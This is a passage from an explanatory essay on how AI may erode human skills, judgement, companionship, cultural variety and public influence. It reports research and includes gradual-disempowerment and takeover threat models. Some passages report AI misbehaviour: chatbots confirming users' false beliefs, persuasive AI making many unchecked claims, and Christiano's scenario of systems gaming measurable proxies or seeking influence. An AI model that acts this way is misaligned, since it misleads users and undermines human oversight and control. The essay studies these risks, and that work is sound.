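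Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs confirming, and that seems fair to both studies. AI also helps patients while it is in use. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Such benefits might justify even a real loss of unaided skill, provided the software stays available, but it doesn't always. Zhou's hospital tried a colonoscopy system for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it.

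### Do students still learn?

A society can also lose a skill because nobody replaces the people who have it, as in the bridge example, where the engineers themselves forgot nothing. The evidence for this kind of loss is stronger than the evidence for forgetting.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which researchers gave GPT-4 to some of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty classes in the autumn of 2023, with four ninety-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Pupils using a version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT scored 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, and pupils using a version that gave teacher-designed hints scored 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had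 used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this harm. Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they would have had little reason to change their habits.

The effect can appear within a quarter of an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American adults solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly early on, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this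 by testing everyone first. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Participants also weren't paid more for solving more problems, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the AI.

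In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside experiments, using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but it is much harder to hand over a problem that requires moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to their time on graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and hardly changed for ten-year-olds. In a related placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when they were unsupervised.

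They had also learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 60% right would now get about 53%. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The data do not show who used AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why students would get worse at word problems under supervision while apparently getting much better at them unsupervised.

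Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found by contrast that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most had asked the AI to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who had not been allowed to use it.

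Both groups in that experiment studied for about the same length of time. On ALEKS, students could stop as soon as they had an answer, and they did. AI may well help people learn more per hour of study while giving them less reason to study, which would reconcile most of the results. If so, better AI tutors would not solve the problem by themselves. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutoring already raised adults' scores on an American graduate admissions test as much as human tutoring did, though nobody checked whether the gains lasted. Those adults had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a teenager at home has to choose to work with the tutor when they could just get the answer.

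There is a similar split in workplaces. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. In another study they cite, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. If that pattern is general, experts can use AI safely because they learned their trade without it, an advantage their successors may not have.

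### Handing over judgement

Teachers can measure a loss of mathematical skill because mathematics has right answers, but it is harder to tell whether someone who asks a machine how to treat her sister is losing her own judgement. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure something close to this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is narrower than the usual sense of disempowerment, since someone with no influence over society could still have accurate beliefs and act on her own values. In their example, a resident is responding to a plan to clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife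 when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her objection, then send the letter even though it misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They had another copy of Claude rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, for instance when the AI confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agents were stalking him. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot, that rate would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe distortion of reality.

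The problems were most common in conversations about private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, the most common use, the rate was below 1%. Some people asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next line. A few regretted it and told the AI "it wasn't me". These cases resemble the loss that Rousse worries about.

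Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on the AI's advice and shown signs of regret, but stayed high when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI simply to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

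Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic. The study covers only Claude and looks at one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months. It probably also misses many cases of regret, because few people return to a chatbot to report a ruined friendship. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on AI reported fading abilities and less self-confidence, but these self-reports don't establish that their abilities declined.

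The rarity of severe cases is reassuring about AI in 2025 but less so about superintelligence, because people would have better reasons to defer to it. Asking for advice from something wiser than yourself is usually sensible, and following good advice may help a person live more in line with her values. But she could lose the ability to tell whether the advice is still good for her.

### AI companions and loneliness

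Some people want a machine's company more than its advice. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for emotional attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and also commonly as a romantic partner.

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. People who used the chatbot daily for a week also felt less lonely after their sessions. The comparison with human company was a weak one, however, because participants talked to someone they had just met in an online experiment.

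Longer trials have found smaller effects. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no significant difference in the participants' social lives or relationships. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran month-long trials with about 3,500 people, varying how strongly the AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship. A month of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as time went on, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. This pattern resembles the early stages of a habit. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI companies and technical researchers have overlooked both addiction and loss of skill.

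The heaviest users are the most worrying group. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. But lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the trial had no group that went without one. The evidence so far suggests that AI companions give brief comfort and do the average adult little good or harm within a month, but no study has yet followed children who grew up with them.

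### What if the machine were better company?

All these trials tested companions that most people would give up for a good friend. A far more capable companion could be funnier than anyone you know, remember everything you have told it, and never be tired or busy. Some people would gain enormously from it. About a quarter of Claude users who showed at least moderate dependence had no working human support, so without an AI companion they may have nobody.

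Everyone else could lose company because meeting a friend takes two people. If two friends who used to spend every evening together each start staying in with a machine companion on half of those evenings, chosen independently, they will both be free on only a quarter of them. They lose three quarters of their meetings, even though each stays in only half the time. Someone who never wanted a companion would also lose company if her friends stayed at home with theirs. Trials that give chatbots to people who don't know one another cannot detect this effect.

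People might also lose patience with one another. Friends are late, tell the same story twice and sometimes say that you are in the wrong. Someone used to a machine companion that does none of this may find friends harder to bear, and may get less practice at being forgiven for her own faults.

A companion that was good for people might behave differently. As Rousse notes, the writer Brian Christian argues that a real carer sometimes goes against what a person wants now for their own good. Such a companion might tell its user to ring her brother, much as the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school made pupils do their own work. Superintelligence would make this easier to build, since the machine could predict when pushing would help. Companies might not sell it, because one that sends its customers out to see their friends may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. Still, people pay for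 gyms and strict piano teachers, so there would be some demand.

Loneliness surveys might not reveal the loss either. In Forster's story, the lecturer Vashti knows several thousand people through the Machine and would not call herself lonely. She is puzzled when her son Kuno asks her to make a two-day journey to see him face to face. If machines were better company than people, measured loneliness could fall to almost nothing while people stopped seeing each other. Someone who thinks only the feeling matters would call that a success, but most parents would probably agree with Kuno that seeing each other in person matters too.

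An AI companion also belongs to a company, which can change it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users grieved as though a partner's personality had changed overnight, and the company restored the feature for existing customers some weeks later. Replika was a fairly crude program, and many of its users presumably still had friends to talk to. A similar change could be harder on people who relied on a far more capable companion and had fewer friends.

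## What would happen to culture?

Friends who meet less often also pass on less culture, such as jokes, recipes and opinions. Culture here means everything people learn from one another, including language, beliefs, art, norms and know-how. Until recently, people learned it only from other people, directly or through things people had made, such as books and recordings. Machines can now write books, teach lessons and choose which songs people hear.

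### How machines enter culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that culture evolves somewhat as species do, through variation, transmission and selection. When a baker tries putting cardamom in her bread, she adds variation to local baking. Transmission happens when her apprentice learns the recipe, and selection happens when customers come back for the cardamom loaf and stop buying the plain one. A change in any of these processes can transform a culture. Between 1300 and 1600, for example, gunpowder from China gave Europeans a new way to fight (variation), the printing press gave them a new way to copy texts (transmission), and the Renaissance gave them a new taste for classical art (selection).

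Machines already help create, transmit and select culture. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go partly through a move that it estimated a human would play only once in 10,000 times. Chatbots transmit culture when, for example, a pupil asks one about the French Revolution and it explains the events in new words. Recommender systems select much of what people see on social media and streaming sites. People also select among machines, since companies train chatbots on users' ratings of their answers.

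A superhuman machine might discover things that people could use but never learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that human groups could preserve a strategy found by a machine, but only if they could learn it, teach it, and see that it worked. Go professionals did this with AlphaGo's ideas. People probably could not learn or teach a million-page proof, so only machines would understand it.

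This raises three separate worries. The first is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas, styles or works across a population. The second is that human artists could lose their audience and their living, even if the machines' work were highly varied. The third is that culture could come to consist of whatever machines are good at spreading, whether or not it benefits anyone.

### Better stories that are more alike

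In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had had help. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories by people who wrote alone. The writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most and caught up with the highest scorers, who gained almost nothing.

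The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale of similarity in meaning, each moved 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to the average of its group. That is about a tenth of the range for stories written without AI, whose scores spanned only about 8 points.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. Suppose writers without AI choose evenly among 20 plots, and readers give their stories 6 out of 10 on average. With AI, their stories average 7 out of 10, but the AI offers only four of the plots, each equally often. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two stories picked at random have different plots.

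| Writers using AI | Average rating | Chance of different plots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 95.0% |
| A tenth | 6.1 | 94.8% |
| Half | 6.5 | 90.0% |
| All | 7.0 | 75.0% |

Every writer who switches to AI gains a point, whatever the others do. The first tenth of writers to switch reduce variety by only 0.2 percentage points, but the last tenth reduce it by 3.8. The extra repetition comes from pairs of writers who both use AI, and such pairs are rare at first. Early experience with AI could therefore lead people to greatly underestimate the eventual loss.

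If all four of the AI's plots were ones nobody had thought of, variety would instead rise slightly at first and fall below its starting level only after a third of the writers had switched. A superhuman machine would presumably know far more than four good plots, so the outcome would depend on whether it offered everyone the same few.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) measured variety in a similar way, using 50 answers for each task and way of working. One task asked why stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing them from an illusion, a huge cloud was passing, or aliens were draining their energy. In all three sample answers from the AI, it attributed the disappearances to a drifting sheet or wave of dark matter. As more people used AI, average quality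 rose and variety generally fell. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer, and less when a person wrote the draft or edited the AI's.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, found that the loss of variety came mainly from letting AI think up the metaphor. Diverse groups of writers kept their advantage when people supplied the ideas and AI helped with the writing. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI characters, and suggests that the loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same AI rather than from AI itself.

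These remedies take little effort, but a writer has little reason to use them. Asking for a more unusual idea risks a worse story, and more variety would mostly benefit other people. The experiments used tasks that took people only minutes. A novelist who spends three years rewriting an AI's suggestion might end up with something very different.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that people would get much more varied ideas by using many different models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on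 average. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same question are bound to look similar. Two descriptions of a phone case will share many words even if the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and changing the instructions made the answers more varied.

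Even so, a river appeared in about 80% of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models. Neither study put its questions to people, and plenty of people might also say that time is a river. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did include a comparison with people, so it is better evidence that AI reduces variety, although it used only the basic version of one model. The fall in variety seems real, but its size is uncertain and partly depends on how people use the models.

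### Machine words in human speech

AI can also affect people's language when they aren't using it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for ChatGPT's favourite words, such as "delve", in unscripted podcasts, because nobody can paste a chatbot's wording into a live conversation. They predicted how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, using other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the prediction.

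It later fell to about 15% below the prediction, around the time people learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

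*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but says that AI may be amplifying words that were already spreading. This is less likely to fully explain Yakura and colleagues' results, because their predictions accounted for earlier trends. They also found no similar jump when they repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT.

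People have always picked up words from newspapers and television, and saying "meticulous" more often harms nobody. The finding matters because chatbots might change more than vocabulary in the same way. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI writing help moved people towards the opinions the model expressed, and moved culturally distinctive writing towards styles the model had been trained on more. A small community could lose its own way of telling stories as a result. The same technology could also help to save the community's language. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people have used language models to revive endangered languages.

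### Would human artists keep an audience?

People have limited time to read, look and listen. Suppose a country's readers finish a new novel 12 million times a year in total. If 10,000 new novels come out each year, each has 1,200 readers on average, and an author who earns £2 per reader makes £2,400. If machines raise the number of novels to 100,000 and people read no more, the averages fall to 120 readers and £240. Famous authors might hardly notice. Beginners would suffer most, because readers would have no reason to choose their books over the others. If beginners stopped writing, there would eventually be no famous human authors either.

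*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a Publishers Weekly report that book output topped 4 million in 2025. AI can't account for all of that, because self-published authors were already releasing huge numbers of books before ChatGPT. Artists also seem to be losing work. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The survey covered only members who chose to respond, so the true shares may be lower.

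People have had similar fears about many earlier inventions. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying books by hand despite the spread of printing. The poet Charles Baudelaire wrote in 1859 that photography was a refuge for failed painters and would corrupt art. In 1906 the American bandleader John Philip Sousa predicted that recorded music would stop amateurs from learning to play. Literature, painting and music all survived, and far more people could enjoy them. But some of the people who made them lost their livelihoods. The American musicians' union counted 22,000 players who lost their jobs in cinemas within about three years of the first talking films.

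These inventions also let more people create. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of digital cameras and editing software, which allow people with little training to take good photographs. Visual effects technology created new professions, and film crews grew. AI could likewise help a father who can't draw illustrate the bedtime story he tells his daughter, and he may not care that many other fathers are making similar pictures.

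The comparison with earlier inventions is weaker for a machine that needs no author. A printing press still needed someone to write the book, and a gramophone needed someone to sing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a reply from the researchers Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who see today's large models as a cultural technology, like the press, that summarises and reorganises what people have made. That view seems reasonable for the models of the mid-2020s, but it would be less so for a superintelligence that could invent whole art forms.

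Human artists might still keep an audience if people value a work because a person made it. Experiments give this idea some support. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people pictures that were all AI-generated but randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People rated the pictures labeled as human-made higher, especially for depth of meaning and how much they were worth.

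Without a label, the advantage can disappear or even reverse. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that people who were not poetry experts could not reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. These readers were more likely to judge a poem human-written if it was by the AI, and they rated the AI's poems higher overall. Telling people that a poem was by AI lowered their ratings.

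Knowing who made something therefore matters to people, but they can't tell by looking. Human artists would need trustworthy labels to show buyers that a person made the work, and forgers with good AI would have a strong reason to fake them. Live performance is safer, because the audience can see who is singing. People who rate art in an experiment also don't have to pay for it, so someone who says that human art is worth more may still choose the machine's picture if it is free and they like it better. People who grow up with machine-made art may not share the preference for human work.

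### Machines that argue better than people

Beliefs also spread because people argue for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared each group's change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

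| Who argued | Preparation | Gain in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

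The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

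Speed explains much of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims each group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly didn't notice when their partner's claims were false.

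In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid and were talking to strangers. Canvassers usually work face to face, where a machine that types has no advantage, and a friend's opinion may count for more than a canvasser's or a machine's.

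Better persuasion could give an advantage to whoever can use it most. A canvasser who spends 14 minutes on each conversation can hold about 30 in a seven-hour day, so reaching a million voters in a month would take about 1,100 canvassers. An AI could hold all of these conversations at once, if that many voters were willing to talk to it for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers would gain influence even if both sides had the same system, because they could decide which positions it argues for.

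Cheap persuasion might also let a small charity compete with a rich one, and people could learn more from a well-informed AI than from a campaign leaflet. Other studies the paper cites have found that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but also into them. So whether public debate gets better or worse depends heavily on whether the AI's claims are true. Listeners seem to be poor judges of that, so the accuracy of the claims would be largely up to the companies that train the models.

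It is unclear how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. In a typical conversation, the AI wrote about 1,800 words over six or so replies, which take seven or eight minutes to read. Three times as many words would take longer to read than the whole conversation lasted, so adding more claims can't help much more. But a more capable machine could choose the few arguments most likely to move a particular person, and could talk to that person every day. No one has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

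### When what spreads is not what serves people

A machine that only slightly favors some kinds of content can change what a culture contains. Suppose that 1% of the stories people share are enraging, and that a recommender system spreads enraging stories 10% more effectively each week than calm ones. After 48 weeks about half of the stories are enraging, and after 97 weeks about 99% are. Real audiences get bored or switch off, so the process would probably stop well before that. But enraging stories can still become much more common without anyone wanting them to.

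Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that platforms usually select for engagement because attention earns them money. Emotionally and morally charged posts hold people's attention, and writers and film-makers notice what platforms promote and make more of it. Generative AI could speed up this cycle by producing thousands of versions of a story and keeping the ones that hold readers' attention best.

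People haven't always chosen well which customs and stories to pass on. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, and publishers were selling sensational crime stories long before computers. Still, people who passed on a custom usually had to live with it, so a community had some reason to drop one that did too much damage. A machine doesn't suffer from the customs it passes on, so that check would be lost. This loss is part of a broader argument that people could lose influence over the institutions around them.

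This problem is harder to detect from within than homogenisation or the loss of artists' incomes. Researchers can count distinct plots and check artists' earnings, but people judge whether their culture is good for them by standards they learned from it. Someone brought up on stories designed to hold attention may find older ones dull. Surveys would then show satisfied audiences, and the platforms' figures would look excellent.

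People noticed the spread of "delve" because they remembered how others had talked before ChatGPT. A child born in 2026 will have no such memory, and there may be no society without AI for comparison. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on the idea that language change is an invisible-hand process, in which many people's ordinary choices add up to something nobody intended. Machine text becomes one more influence on those choices, so researchers have to separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Older people have also always complained about the young, so their complaints are easy to dismiss even when they are right.

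Researchers can look for harm to culture without relying on taste, for example by measuring whether people sleep less or see fewer friends. They can also pay some people to leave a platform for a month, then ask whether they want to go back. These methods would not reveal that a kind of story had disappeared if nobody alive had ever heard one. Engineers can build recommender systems that favour variety or mutual understanding, though a company that used one might lose viewers to its rivals.

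## Could people lose influence without a machine takeover?

Competition for viewers can damage a culture even if none of the companies involved wants to harm anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such pressures could together cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment means that machines replace people step by step in all three without anyone seizing power.

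### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.
2. AI reduces that dependence by offering a cheaper or better replacement in nearly every role, including those of manager, official, artist and friend.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people involved. A firm that waits for a human decision loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits may lose a battle.
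4. When people lose influence in one domain, their defences in the others weaken too.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's influence could shrink until they had no way to get it back. In the worst case, people could no longer secure enough resources to stay alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so even losing it for a century might not qualify.

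The premise about competition is strongest for firms and armies. A tax office that keeps its clerks won't lose taxpayers to a rival, and a law can require a person to take part, as when a notary has to witness a sale.

The paper's premise about defences goes beyond the intelligence curse, which mostly concerns the state. People have often used their strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another. British mill workers in the 1840s struggled to get shorter hours from their employers, since a mill that closed early lost orders to those that stayed open. Most of the workers couldn't vote either. But workers, clergymen and even some mill owners campaigned for years, and in 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken people's influence over employers, governments and public opinion at about the same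 time, so that people couldn't use their influence over one to make up for losing it over another.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 people to handle claims. It pays each of them £40,000 a year, and the government collects £10,000 of that in tax. The company replaces 900 of them with an AI service that costs £12 million a year. It saves £24 million a year, and its rivals soon have to do the same or charge higher premiums.

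The government loses £9 million a year in tax on wages. If half of the AI company's £12 million is profit and the tax rate on profits is 25%, the government gets £1.5 million back. It also collects tax on the insurer's savings until competition forces the insurer to pass them on to customers. If the same thing happens in many industries and the clerks don't find other work, the government comes to depend on a handful of AI companies for tax revenue.

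Those companies then gain political influence. A minister proposes requiring a person to review every rejected insurance claim. The country's largest AI company, which now pays more tax than any other firm, warns that it will build its next data centre abroad if the rule passes. The clerks' union could once have responded with a strike, but it has few members left.

Voters could still insist on the rule, but by now they learn about politics mainly from chatbots and machine-made articles and videos. Even if every story is true, a system that selects stories for attention will favour one about a widow who waited five months for a human reviewer over a dull explanation of why review matters. The AI company can also run a campaign, using systems that are more persuasive than professional canvassers. Voters come to see the rule as red tape, and the minister drops it. Banks can now replace their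 staff more cheaply, and the loop starts again with fewer wage-earners and richer AI companies.

Each step has some precedent, but nobody has seen the whole sequence happen. The step from lost jobs to passive voters is probably the weakest, because people who lose their jobs may get angry and take more interest in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. It wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its case for taxing early doesn't depend on that claim.

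The loop could also start in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. *Memetic Capture* (2026) takes this view and treats social media's effect on elections as proof that the process is under way. The evidence for that is mixed. In an experiment reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 American election. The users' political attitudes hardly changed. Three months is too short to rule out effects that build up over a decade, but the result counts against calling the matter proven.

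### Why aligned machines might not break the loop

Every machine in the insurance example could be perfectly aligned. The claims system does what the insurer wants, the news system does what its publisher wants, and the campaign system does what the AI company wants, but none of them is meant to protect the public's influence.

Honest advice might not be enough either. Suppose ten insurers can each save £24 million a year by replacing their staff. Each replacement also weakens public institutions, and the ten owners would together pay £30 million a year to avoid that, or £3 million each. An owner who replaces her staff gains £24 million and bears £3 million of the harm, so she is £21 million better off whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each gains £24 million and bears £30 million of harm, so each ends up £6 million worse off than if nobody had. A truthful assistant could explain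 this to every owner, and each would still give up £21 million a year by holding back alone. The owners need an agreement or a law, as the mill owners did.

Sharma and colleagues expect a milder problem to come first, when people who use AI assistants compete with people who don't. Members of the British House of Commons already appear to use chatbots to help write speeches. If this makes speeches quicker to write but less true to what the members believe, politics could move away from human values even while people still hold every political job.

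### Two related scenarios

An earlier scenario does depend on misaligned machines. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, though much of what they care about is hard to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, so a powerful system told to lower the count might discourage victims from coming forward. Investors could likewise grow richer on paper while losing control over what their companies did. Christiano argued that catastrophe would probably not come from one malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

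Christiano called this slow failure "going out with a whimper". In the other half of his essay, "going out with a bang", systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown.

The slow half of Christiano's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment but has a different cause. In his version of the insurance example, the claims system has learned to make customers feel well treated instead of treating them well. Better ways of specifying what people want would fix that. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, the public would lose influence over the insurer and the state even if the system settled every claim fairly.

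The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes harms that accumulate until society breaks down. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they leave it unable to absorb a shock. For example, a cyberattack that closed the banks for a week would do far more damage in a country where people had seen so many fake videos that they ignored official announcements.

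*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control", but the two risks call for different defences. Backup systems and stronger security would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but would do little against gradual disempowerment, which could end in an extremely stable society that functions well but gives people no say in how it is run.

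### Would people fight back?

Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog that stays in a pot of slowly heating water until it boils. Real frogs tend to jump out, and Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to try to escape too. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. They say little about feedback in the other direction, in which a loss provokes strikes, protests and new laws.

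How much influence people lose depends on how strongly each loss leads to further losses and how strongly people resist. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and AI costs them 10. If every loss causes a further loss half as large, they lose 20 points in total. If every further loss is nine tenths as large, they eventually lose all 100. Resistance makes the fraction smaller, and strong enough resistance could turn losses into gains. Nobody knows what the fraction would be, so a scenario that leaves out resistance can show that total disempowerment is possible but not that it is likely.

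Jedlička gives many historical examples of workers resisting new technology. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trades. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. He describes the direct effects of both as often short-lived, but this may understate what the labourers achieved. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers were slow to bring the threshing machines back. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

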